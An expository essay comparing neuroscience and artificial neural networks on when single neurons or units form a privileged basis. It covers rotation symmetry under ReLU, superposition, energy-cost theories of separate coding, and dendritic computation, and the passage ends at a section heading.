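# Privileged bases in brains and artificial neural networks: when is a single unit the right unit of description?

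## What a basis is and when one basis is privileged

A brain responds to each input with the firing rates of many nerve cells, and an artificial neural network responds with many numbers at each stage of its calculation. A scientist can describe these quantities one at a time or together as a single pattern. Neuroscientists have long disagreed over which description is right. Researchers who study artificial networks now face the same choice, and they have made it more exact by asking whether the individual quantities form a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that something about the system distinguishes from all the other sets one could use.

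### The neuron doctrine and the population doctrine

The neuron doctrine takes the single nerve cell, or neuron, as the basic element of the nervous system. It began as a claim about anatomy. Near the end of the nineteenth century, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued that nervous tissue consists of discrete cells, while the Italian histologist Camillo Golgi thought it was one continuous network. Cajal's view prevailed and is not at issue in the present dispute. McGuire (2025), in *Thinking About Neuron Doctrines*, separates the structural claim that neurons are discrete from the functional claim that the neuron is what computes. The first does not entail the second, because discrete cells might compute only as a group.

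Functional versions of the doctrine also differ in scope. On McGuire's account, the physiologist Charles Sherrington, writing in 1906, was concerned with lower-order functions of the nervous system, and Horace Barlow with sensation and perception in his 1972 paper "Single units and sensation: A neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology?" The philosopher Rosa Cao reads the doctrine as covering behaviour and mental states too, and thinks neuroscience should abandon it. McGuire distinguishes a causal reading, on which neurons are the most important causes of the function in question, from a methodological one, on which neuroscientists do well to organise their work around neurons. Evidence that astrocytes (brain cells that are not neurons) take part in signalling between neurons counts against the causal reading, at least for cognition and behaviour, but may not undermine the methodological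 one.

Following the functional doctrine, physiologists looked for each neuron's receptive field, the specific feature of the sensory world that activates it. They expected a group of neurons to divide into specialized types, each coding for a different variable. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, this approach revealed much about early visual cortex but worked less well in associative and motor areas. The activity of neurons in motor cortex, for instance, varied with the trajectory and speed of a movement as well as with muscle forces and joint torques.

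The population doctrine takes the joint activity of many neurons as the fundamental element of computation. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, argued that the field was moving this way, drawing on work on correlated variability between neurons, decoding, neural dynamics and artificial neural networks. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that assemblies of cells wired together produce reverberating activity that nobody could understand by isolating each cell. They regard the ability to record from many neurons at once as new, along with a set of geometrical concepts for the results. They sympathise with the call to replace the older doctrine, but hold that adopting a new level of analysis doesn't require giving up the others.

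*Cellular computation and cognition* argues that individual neurons contribute far more to computation and memory than standard neural network models allow. *The challenge of defining a neural population*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that neuroscientists group cells in a largely arbitrary way and that the "population" may be no more than a useful fiction. That objection has some force, because an anatomist can find the boundary of a neuron, while the boundary of a recorded population often depends on where the electrodes were placed.

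### Activation vectors, bases and rotations

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal two pictures and records from two neurons. The neurons fire at 30 and 40 spikes per second for picture A, and at 40 and 30 for picture B. Each pair of numbers is an *activation vector*, which we can plot as a point with the first neuron's rate on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. With a hundred neurons, the vector has a hundred entries and lies in a space with a hundred axes. We can't draw that space, but we calculate lengths, distances and angles in it the same way as in two dimensions.

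Artificial networks also have activation vectors. Each layer of a network multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a table of learned numbers, the weights, and usually passes the result through a simple fixed function. The list a layer outputs for one input is its activation vector, and each entry is a *unit*.

A *basis* is the set of axes used to read off a vector's coordinates. The *native basis* is the one the system comes with, which has one axis per neuron in a recording or one per unit in a network. Other bases describe the same points equally well. If we turn the two axes on the sheet by 45 degrees, one of them runs along the diagonal on which both neurons fire equally. Picture A, formerly (30, 40), now has the coordinates (49.5, 7.1), and picture B has (49.5, −7.1). The new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the two firing rates, each divided by √2. This change of axes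 is a *rotation*, which keeps the axes perpendicular and preserves all lengths and distances. Both points are still 50 from the origin and about 14.1 from each other.

The rotation changes the *tuning*, the way each coordinate varies from one stimulus to the next. In the native basis, both neurons distinguish the pictures, but neither does so very sharply. In the rotated basis, the first coordinate has no tuning because it is the same for both pictures, while the second is strongly tuned because it carries the whole difference. The distances and angles between activation vectors, the *population geometry*, therefore don't determine the tuning along individual axes, although the tuning of all the neurons together does determine the geometry.

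Primary visual cortex provides a standard example of the same point with more neurons. Each neuron responds most to lines of one orientation, and its firing rate traces a bell-shaped curve as the orientation changes. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* describes how the activation vectors for all orientations form a ring, which mirrors the circular variable they encode. One can derive the ring from the bell-shaped curves but not the curves from the ring's shape, because rotating the ring preserves its shape but changes the curves that its coordinates trace.

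A measure can include every neuron in the population and still depend on the native axes. Ebitz and Hayden report Jaegle and colleagues' finding that in inferotemporal cortex, a visual region, the direction of the activation vector encodes which object is in view and its magnitude predicts how well the object will later be remembered. Ebitz and Hayden explain magnitude as the sum of activity across neurons. Rotating the basis never changes the vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of squares, but it can change the plain sum. For picture A, the sum is 70 spikes per second in the native basis and about 56.6 in the rotated one.

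### The symmetry test

The choice of axes can matter to the observer without making any difference to the system. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Toy Models of Superposition* using word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that come next by its inverse, M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The model gives the same output for every input, although each coordinate of the embedding now holds something different. Elhage and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect the original coordinates to be special, and they call such a basis non-privileged.

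The argument relies on there being nothing but multiplication between the embedding and the next weights. Most networks put a nonlinear function in between. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W_out φ(W_in x),

where x is the input, W_in and W_out are weights, and φ is the function in the middle. Write z for W_in x, the hidden vector before φ acts on it. To change the hidden axes by an invertible matrix Q, replace W_in with Q W_in and W_out with W_out Q⁻¹. The altered network computes W_out Q⁻¹ φ(Qz). For this to match the original whatever the weights, the matrix has to pass through φ unharmed:

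φ(Qz) = Q φ(z) for every z.

If φ is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, every invertible Q satisfies the condition, as in the word-embedding case. Very few choices of Q satisfy it if φ is an *elementwise nonlinearity*, a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A familiar example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A two-dimensional example shows the failure. ReLU maps z = (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate z by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entries. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so undoing the rotation in W_out does not restore the original network.

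Swapping the two coordinates of (1, −1) before ReLU and swapping them back afterwards gives the same result as ReLU alone. The vector becomes (−1, 1), then (0, 1), then (1, 0). Tripling the first coordinate before ReLU and dividing it by three afterwards also leaves the result unchanged. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate does change the result, because (1, 1) goes through ReLU unchanged and flips back to (1, −1). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that the matrices that can be undone after ReLU in this way are exactly the permutations of the coordinates combined with positive rescalings. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations can be undone. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, every such matrix is also a permutation combined with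 a rescaling.

Godfrey and colleagues use a slightly looser condition, in which the matrix after φ may differ from the one before it. For example, if φ squares each coordinate, tripling a coordinate before φ multiplies it by nine afterwards, and the next weights can compensate by dividing by nine. For ReLU the two matrices are always the same, so the looser condition allows no additional matrices. Godfrey and colleagues also show that the allowed matrices for ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself. The changes of basis that ReLU permits are therefore enough to determine the native axes, up to sign.

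The test requires exact agreement on every possible input, but a trained network might work without it. If all the hidden values were positive before and after a rotation, ReLU would leave them unchanged and the rotation would do no harm. Godfrey and colleagues tested this in small image classifiers. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data so that they could adapt. The classifiers recovered well after a random permutation and rescaling. They lost significantly more accuracy after a random rotation, which shows that ReLU's axes matter on the images such a network actually processes.

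A nonlinear function does not have to privilege the native basis. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, constructs functions that change a vector's length by a nonlinear rule and leave its direction alone. One such function might replace the length r with tanh(r), which levels off at 1. Applied directly to (1, −1), it gives about (0.63, −0.63). If the vector is first rotated to (√2, 0), the function gives about (0.89, 0), and reversing the rotation gives (0.63, −0.63) again. The result is the same for every rotation because rotations preserve length. ReLU singles out the axes because it acts on one coordinate at a time.

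### Five questions in one word

So far "privileged" has meant that the computed function distinguishes the axes. Researchers also have other things in mind when they call a neuron or a unit the right thing to look at, and the word tends to run at least five questions together:

1. Function: does the computation that the system performs change if one rotates the axes?
2. Training: does the process that forms the system favour these axes over their rotations?
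3. Physical separateness: is each axis a distinct physical thing?
4. Convergence of axes: does the same tuning recur along native axes in systems that formed independently?
5. Alignment with content: does an axis agree with a property that one can name, such as animacy or grammatical number?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. For example, training can favour a basis that the computed function does not depend on. Suppose that a layer is purely linear, so that the next weights can absorb any rotation of it, and that the network's designer adds to the training objective a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in the layer's activation vector. The penalty is 2 for (1, −1) but about 1.41 for the rotated vector (√2, 0), so training will favour vectors that lie along the native axes. A penalty on the sum of squares would be 2 for both vectors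 and would favour neither. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists regularisers (penalties of this kind) among the possible sources of distinguished directions, along with normalisers, initialisers and optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). Bird notes that one can rotate the hidden axes of a network built from his direction-preserving functions without changing its output, but that most second-order optimisers will then treat the rotated copy differently.

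Experiments suggest that training makes use of the axes an activation function distinguishes, although it could in principle ignore them. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from an internal code. He gave them activation functions that act separately along directions he chose, mostly different from the native axes, and kept other likely sources of privilege out of the training. Before training, the activation vectors showed no preference for the chosen directions. After training, they clustered around those directions, and not around the native axes where the two differed. The effect was uneven, involving around 90 per cent of the data in some planes and close to none in many others. The networks were small, and the result may not carry over to large ones, but it does show that activations don't cluster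 around axes merely because the computer stores them as coordinates.

Physical separateness is also independent of function. If two cables carry the left and right channels of a stereo recording, an engineer could instead send the sum of the channels down one cable and the difference down the other, each divided by √2, and recover left and right perfectly at the far end. The listener hears no difference as long as the cables transmit faithfully. But if the signal is so strong that each cable cuts it off above some voltage, the two arrangements give different results, because the cut-off acts on each cable separately, much as ReLU acts on each unit. The cables are physically separate in both cases, but the choice of axes affects the output only when there is a cut-off. A neuron is physically separate like a cable, with its own membrane and energy use. ReLU privileges the axis of a unit in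 a software network even though that unit is only an entry in an array.

Axes that matter to a network's function also need not recur in another trained network. Godfrey and colleagues took pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starting points and joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a connecting matrix. If the units of the two networks corresponded one to one, a matrix that only permutes and rescales them would be enough. With such a matrix, the combined network stayed within 10 per cent of the original accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. An unrestricted linear map did appreciably better and lost almost no accuracy. Much of the difference between two trained networks is therefore in the order and scale of their units, but the units do not match exactly one to one.

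Even when axes recur, people may not be able to name what they respond to. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features (the properties of the input that a network represents) as properties humans understand. They give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, which might have discovered an important chemical structure that nobody would at first recognise. If several such programs each devoted a unit to that structure, the unit would recur even though nobody could yet name what it responds to.

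We can also construct a nameable axis when the network's function doesn't depend on the choice of basis. Elhage and colleagues mention that the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman" gives a direction for gender. If we rotate the embedding so that this direction becomes the first coordinate, and undo the rotation in the next weights, the model has a native axis for gender but computes exactly what it did before. Another rotation would remove that axis. A nameable unit is therefore weak evidence on its own that the basis is privileged. The evidence is stronger if native axes carry nameable content more often than rotated ones do.

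### Several meanings on one axis

Conversely, an axis that matters to the function need not have a single meaning. According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes. This is why it is worth asking what a unit means, but many units in trained networks are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

Elhage and colleagues explain much of this by *superposition*: a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. They trained a small ReLU network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network represented only the two most important, along perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At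 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five evenly spaced directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. This interference does little damage when features are rarely active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out some of it. High-dimensional spaces can fit many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition doesn't need a privileged basis, so it can also occur in a word embedding.

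With five features and two units, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. But a unit can respond to several features without any superposition. If just two features lie along perpendicular directions halfway between the native axes of a two-dimensional space, both units respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own unit. Neuroscientists say that neurons have *mixed selectivity* when they respond to several task variables at once. This could in principle result from superposition or from features that don't line up with the native axes, and one can't tell which from the tuning of a single neuron. One has to know how many features the whole population represents and in which directions they lie.

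## Cortical neurons as physically separate units

A membrane encloses each nerve cell in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. That boundary alone does not make the choice of axes matter to what the cortex computes. But a neuron also has a threshold, cannot fire at a negative rate, and uses energy for every spike. Any of these properties could distinguish the axes that correspond to single neurons from rotated ones. Some biologists doubt that the neuron is the smallest unit of computation, or even a self-contained one.

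### Thresholds, firing rates and cell types

A cortical neuron receives signals from thousands of other cells at contacts called synapses. These signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon. Spikes are all-or-none. An input just below the threshold produces no spike, and a much stronger one produces more spikes but not larger ones.

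The threshold is an elementwise nonlinearity because it acts on each neuron's total input separately. Suppose two neurons fire whenever their input reaches 1, and both receive 0.9. Neither fires. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.27 and 0, and the first neuron fires. With a spike written as 1 and silence as 0, the output is now (1, 0). Rotating it back gives (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0, 0), so the rotation changes the result, as it did with ReLU. Over a limited range, a neuron's average firing rate may rise almost in proportion to its input, and a rotation would change the result little there. But for every neuron, that range ends where the rate reaches zero.

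In the earlier example with two pictures, picture B had a coordinate of −7.1 on the axis for the difference between the neurons, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. A brain could represent this coordinate with one neuron by adding a baseline of 7.1 spikes per second, so that the neuron is silent for picture B and fires at 14.2 for picture A. It could also use two neurons, one for positive differences and one for negative ones. Much of the argument about energy depends on which method the brain uses.

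Cortical neurons also fall into types that switch on different genes and send their axons to different places. Some large pyramidal cells (named for the shape of their cell bodies) project out of the cortex, for instance to the spinal cord, while most inhibitory cells connect only to near neighbours. Excitatory cells raise the voltage of their targets, and inhibitory cells lower it. A rotated axis that mixed the two would need output connections of both signs, which a single cortical cell generally does not have. These differences rule out many rotations, but they distinguish only groups of neurons. They give no reason to reject a rotation among a hundred excitatory cells that switch on the same genes and have the same targets.

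### What a spike costs

After each electrical signal, cells pump ions back across their membranes using energy from a molecule called ATP. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated where this energy goes in rodents. Spikes used 47 per cent. The effects of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, on receiving cells used 34 per cent, maintaining the resting voltage 13 per cent, and recycling glutamate 3 per cent.

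The BioNumbers entry *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* reproduces Attwell and Laughlin's calculation for a single neuron. Each spike uses about 7.1 × 10⁸ ATP molecules, 3.84 × 10⁸ for the pulse itself and 3.28 × 10⁸ for the glutamate signalling it sets off. At four spikes per second, which Attwell and Laughlin took as the upper value for the mean rate, this comes to 2.85 × 10⁹ molecules per second. Maintaining the resting voltage brings the total to 3.29 × 10⁹. A silent neuron therefore uses about 13 per cent as much energy as one firing at that rate. Peter Lennie's *The cost of cortical computation* (2003) estimates energy use in human cortex and concludes that spikes use enough energy to limit the share of neurons that can be substantially active at once, possibly to fewer than 1 per cent.

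Later work lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. Mammalian spikes use less than those in the squid giant axon, and BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms* refers readers to an updated breakdown by Harris and colleagues (2012) that takes this into account. If, for illustration, spikes used a third of the energy estimated in 2001, their share would fall from 47 to about 23 per cent. Synaptic signalling would make up most of the rest, and because it also increases with every spike, the revision changes the breakdown of energy use more than the advantage of firing sparingly.

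On these figures, energy use rises with the plain sum of firing rates. Rotating the axes changes that sum, and only the sum along the native axes, one per neuron, corresponds to the energy the cells spend.

Axons take up space and energy, so limits on wiring could also favor neurons that each carry one variable. Suppose 100 neurons carry 100 variables and a target cell needs just one of them. If each neuron carries one variable, the target needs one axon. If every neuron carries an even mixture, it needs 100. Total wiring length differs between these cases, but a penalty on the sum of squared connection strengths would be the same, since one connection of strength 1 and a hundred of strength 0.1 both give 1. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that target cells need the variables separately. A target that needs the mixture requires the least wiring when a single neuron already carries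 it.

### Why costs could separate variables

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the energy argument. They considered neurons whose firing rates are weighted sums of several independent variables plus a baseline, where all the variables have the same variance and the same symmetrical range. Among all such codes with non-negative rates and a given total variance, the codes with the lowest mean squared activity are those in which every neuron responds to at most one variable.

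Two variables are enough to see why. Let x and y be independent and uniform between −a and a, so that each has mean 0 and variance a²/3. If each variable has its own neuron, the rates are

z₁ = x + a and z₂ = y + a,

where a is the smallest baseline that keeps the rates from going negative. The mean square of a quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Each neuron therefore costs a²/3 + a² = 4a²/3, and the pair costs 8a²/3.

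Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (x + y)/√2 + √2a and z₂ = (x − y)/√2 + √2a.

The variances are still a²/3, but x + y can be as low as −2a, so the first neuron needs a baseline of √2a, as does the second. Each neuron's mean squared firing rate is therefore a²/3 + 2a² = 7a²/3. The total for the pair is 14a²/3, 75 per cent more than before. If firing rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline, and the total would be 2a²/3 for each code.

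For a rotation by any angle θ, the cost is 8a²/3 + 2a²|sin 2θ|. The cost has a sharp corner at θ = 0, and a rotation of 5 degrees raises it by 13 per cent. If a learning process could respond to this cost, it would favour removing even slight mixing.

Squared activity is a convenient measure of energy use, but the ATP figures suggest that energy use is proportional to the number of spikes. The choice of measure makes little difference in this example. The mean rates add up to 2a for the separate code and 2.83a for the mixed one, so mixing still uses 41 per cent more energy.

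Whittington and colleagues also trained networks with penalties on negative activity, total activity and the weights. In one task, the network received a random rotation of six independent variables and had to output six random mixtures of them. The hidden units came to respond to single variables, although both the input and the output mixed the variables. In supervised networks trained this way on a nonlinear mapping, the earlier layers contained mixed units, and the mixing decreased progressively towards the output.

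### Extremes that never coincide

The separate code is better in the example because x and y sometimes reach their lowest values together, so the mixed neuron needs a large baseline. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where x and y never reach their lowest values together.

Suppose x and y still range from −a to a, but only combinations with |x| + |y| ≤ a occur, all equally often. These points fill a diamond instead of a square. The two variables remain uncorrelated, and each now has variance a²/6. A neuron for x alone still needs a baseline of a, so the separate code has a total mean squared activity of 2(a²/6 + a²) = 7a²/3. But x + y never falls below −a, so a mixed neuron needs a baseline of only a/√2. The total for the mixed code is 2(a²/6 + a²/2) = 4a²/3, which is 43 per cent less.

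The diamond is the square rotated by 45 degrees. One could therefore say that each "mixed" neuron codes a single variable, the sum or the difference, and that the experimenter labelled the wrong variables. The theory does not determine which labels are right. It predicts that neurons will align with the directions in which the data vary over a rectangular range, so an experimenter who has labelled other directions will find mixed selectivity.

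Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for codes that are linear, allow perfect recovery of the variables, and keep both squared activity and squared weights as low as possible. For two variables s₁ and s₂, both shifted to have mean zero, separate coding is optimal if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every mixed pair of weights w₁ and w₂. The minima run over the data, the angle brackets stand for an average, and each variable is oriented so that its lowest value lies no further from zero than its highest. The first term is the squared baseline that a mixed neuron would need, and the right-hand side holds the squared baselines of two separate neurons. The middle term accounts for correlation.

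If the variables are uncorrelated and both have a minimum of −a, separate coding is optimal if a circle of radius a fits inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. The square meets this condition, and would still meet it if its corners were trimmed without cutting into the circle, but the diamond does not. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point switched the optimum from separate to mixed coding.

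Two variables therefore do not have to be statistically independent to get separate neurons. They can be strongly correlated, provided that every combination of their extreme values occurs at least occasionally. Conversely, uncorrelated variables can be mixed in the same neurons if some of those combinations never occur. For example, cos t and cos 2t are uncorrelated, but they never reach their minimums together, because cos 2t is at its minimum only when cos t is zero. Dorrell and colleagues showed that networks representing two frequencies mix them if one is a whole-number multiple of the other, and separate them if their ratio is irrational.

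They also tested the idea on a small ReLU network that was given an image with one lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, separate hidden units encoded the two answers. Removing combinations of answers at the corners of the range made the units mix the two, but removing those along the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically.

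A weakness of the exact condition is that it counts a corner combination even if the animal meets it only once in its life, because the theory requires perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very improbable combinations no longer affected the optimal code. Brains presumably tolerate some error too, so researchers testing the condition would have to establish how often a combination must occur before it affects the neurons.

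### Reward and position in entorhinal cortex

Some biological evidence comes from entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. Its grid cells fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, forming a hexagonal pattern. Dorrell and colleagues compare two recordings from 2019. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the pattern, but the cells still coded only position. Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern warped towards the rewarded places, so the cells responded to a mixture of position and reward.

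Whittington and colleagues had attributed the warping to a dependence between the animal's position and the rewards or its own behaviour, but reward and position were dependent in both experiments. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to which combinations of reward and position were possible. Butler's animals sometimes foraged for randomly scattered food, so a reward could turn up anywhere, whereas Boccara's team fixed the possible reward sites for the day. In a simulated network with the same penalties, units for position and reward stayed separate unless all of the training rooms had fixed rewards.

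This explanation fits both recordings, but Dorrell and colleagues devised it after the results were known. The experiments also differed in other ways. Whittington and colleagues note that the animals in the warping experiment ran the same paths from reward to reward, which might itself have changed the firing. Based on the simulation, a sharper test would be to add a few sessions with random rewards to Boccara's procedure and see whether the warping goes away.

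Variables the experimenter has overlooked can mislead any such test. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal keeping track of three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each unit coded the position of one object. But an analyst who knew about only two of the objects would have classed the units for the third as mixed, because the third object's position was partly predictable from the other two.

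### Codes that use opposing pairs

A more serious limit is that the theorem applies only if each neuron's rate is a linear function of the variables, with a baseline to keep it from going negative. This excludes the other way to avoid negative rates, which is to represent positive and negative values with different neurons. Whittington and colleagues added this limit in a correction after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in one of their proofs.

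Four neurons can encode the mixed coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2 without a baseline. One fires in proportion to u when u is positive and is otherwise silent, another does the same for −u, and the other two encode v in the same way. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other recovers the coordinate. With a = 1, this code has a mean squared activity of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with four neurons and the same total squared read-out weight. Whittington and colleagues prove that no non-negative code with that read-out weight can have a lower mean squared activity than 2/3.

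Only one neuron in each pair is active at any moment, so the total squared activity is u² + v², which is the same for every rotation. Pairs devoted to x and to y would have the same total as the mixed pairs. A penalty on squared activity therefore no longer favors separating the variables when neurons come in opposing pairs.

If each spike uses a fixed amount of energy, whether separate or mixed pairs use less depends on how the variables are distributed. If x and y are uniform, the mean rates add up to a for separate pairs and about 0.94a for mixed ones, so mixing uses slightly less energy. If each variable is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise equals a or −a, mixing uses 34 per cent more. In simulations by Whittington and colleagues, a penalty that encourages sparse activity did not separate the variables, which is consistent with the uniform case. A penalty that encourages sparse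 weights did not separate them either, although the simulated units had no positions in space and so no wiring to shorten.

How widely the energy argument applies therefore depends on how cortical neurons handle negative values. If its variable is evenly distributed, a linear neuron with a baseline fires at half its maximum rate on average, but many cortical neurons fire far less. These neurons look more like members of opposing pairs. The theorem doesn't guarantee separate coding for such pairs, so the case for it rests on simulations, some of them fairly persuasive. Whittington and colleagues trained networks to predict the locations of an animal and of objects around it. With ReLU, the units split into one group resembling grid cells and another resembling cells that respond at a set distance and direction from an object. Without ReLU, they formed a single group with no clear pattern.

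### Computation inside the neuron

So far we have treated each neuron as simply adding up its inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching extensions of the cell, and signals on a branch can interact before they reach the cell body. Much of this interaction involves NMDA receptors, channels that let current in only if glutamate is present and the local voltage is already raised. Two inputs close together on a branch can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

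Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this complexity by asking how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They began with the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that sums its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes at millisecond precision with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classical comparison between a neuron and an artificial unit therefore holds for this simple model.

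They then tried to fit a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. Fully connected networks did not fit it well, but a network that processes its input as a sequence in time, with seven layers of 128 channels each, scored 0.991. Some channels in the first layer responded only to inputs near the cell body, and others almost only to inputs at the far end of the dendritic tree. The abstract of the published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. It also reports that one hidden layer was enough once the NMDA receptors were removed, so these receptors were the main reason more layers were needed.

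*In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University brain research centre ELSC, equates one cortical neuron with roughly 600 to 900 artificial ones. The number may be higher for human cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size imitate models of human cells from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than they imitate models of the corresponding rat cells.

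These numbers measure how hard it is to imitate a neuron with a particular kind of network, and they don't imply that the cell contains seven successive stages. The imitated neuron was also a simulation receiving random inputs, not a neuron recorded in a live animal. ELSC leaves open how much of this capacity the brain uses.

Even if the brain uses all the computation that dendrites can perform, each neuron still sends a single train of spikes down its axon, and that train is what distant cells receive. Dendritic computation is therefore evidence against the neuron as the smallest computing element, but much weaker evidence against it as an axis for the signals that pass between cells. It may even strengthen the case for the native basis, because interactions on a dendritic branch depend on which axons end there. Replacing those axons' signals with rotated mixtures would change when the branch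 reaches its local threshold.

Because neurons have dendrites, one number per neuron can leave out part of its state. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) built a network whose model neurons receive sensory input in one electrical compartment and feedback from higher areas in another, as pyramidal cells appear to do. The network used this separation to coordinate learning across its layers, and it learned to categorise images better than a network with one layer. Describing the state of such a neuron takes at least two numbers, and a record of its spikes provides only one.

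### Signals that bypass the synapse

Neurons also influence each other by routes other than ordinary synapses. Gap junctions are channels that join the insides of two cells and let current flow directly between them. In the cortex, they are common among inhibitory cells of the same type. A neuron's electrical activity also creates a field outside the cell that slightly shifts the voltage of neighbouring cells. Transmitters such as dopamine can diffuse beyond the synapse and affect many cells at once. *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux* (Bullock et al., 2005) concluded that Cajal's anatomical principle had partly held up, but that the doctrine no longer covered important aspects of how neurons function.

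When a gap junction joins two identical cells, current flows between them until their voltages are equal, so the difference between the voltages decays faster than their sum. The natural axes for this coupling are therefore the sum and the difference, which are the native axes rotated by 45 degrees. The spike threshold still acts on each cell separately, so the pair has two sets of special axes: the sum and difference for voltages below threshold, and the individual cells for spikes. If the coupling is strong enough, the cells fire together, and recording either one gives nearly the same result.

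If a diffusing transmitter multiplied the firing rates of all neurons in a region by the same factor, it would not favour any choice of axes, because uniform scaling commutes with every rotation. Real transmitters act only on cells with the right receptors, so they distinguish between groups of cells. Electric fields weaken with distance and affect neighbouring cells together, though the effect on any one cell is usually small. Neurons still have firing thresholds under these influences, so each remains a distinct unit. But neurons are not isolated, and a complete account of a patch of cortex would need some variables that don't belong to any single cell.

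### Physical reality and explanation

A neuron can be physically real without being the right unit for explaining behaviour. The energy theory, for example, predicts that each neuron will respond to at most one variable, but it allows any number of neurons to share that variable. If 200 cells all code the animal's position, losing one will barely affect where the animal goes. The position signal carried by the whole group explains the animal's route, even though every native axis aligns perfectly with a nameable variable.

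Stimulating or silencing a single neuron may not reveal its normal role in behaviour. Stimulating one pyramidal cell in a rat's motor cortex can move the rat's whiskers, but the rat may not normally rely on that one cell to move them. Silencing a cell may change nothing even if the cell normally contributes, because other cells may take over. Each neuron has its own membrane, but that doesn't show that neurons are the better units of explanation. Showing this requires comparing them with other axes, for example by testing whether activity along single-neuron axes predicts or changes behaviour more effectively than equally strong activity along rotated axes.

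### Which costs artificial networks share

Some of the features that set a neuron apart have close counterparts in artificial networks, and others have none.

| In cortex | In ordinary artificial networks |
|---|---|
| Spike threshold | Elementwise nonlinearities such as ReLU |
| Rates that cannot be negative | ReLU, but not linear layers; GELU allows slightly negative values |
| Energy used by each spike | Usually nothing; some designers add a penalty on activity |
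| Upkeep of synapses | Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights |
| Length of wiring | Usually nothing, since units have no positions |
| Cell types, with excitatory or inhibitory output | Usually nothing within a layer |

Dorrell and colleagues name ReLU and weight decay as the common machine-learning counterparts of non-negative firing rates and efficient weights. But in their theory, only the penalty on activity pushes variables into separate units. Weight decay doesn't, because rotating the hidden axes leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Whittington and colleagues observe that designers seldom penalise activity, although variational autoencoders, which learn a compressed and deliberately noisy code, include a comparable term. Processors also use roughly the same energy to multiply by 0.1 as by 10, so the hardware adds no penalty on activity.

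In the lit-pixel experiment, the hidden units separated the two answers under the full set of constraints but not without them. A standard ReLU network has only the non-negative rates and, often, the weight penalty. If its units align with single variables, the energy argument for cortex probably doesn't explain why.

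## Association cortex, where neurons respond to several variables

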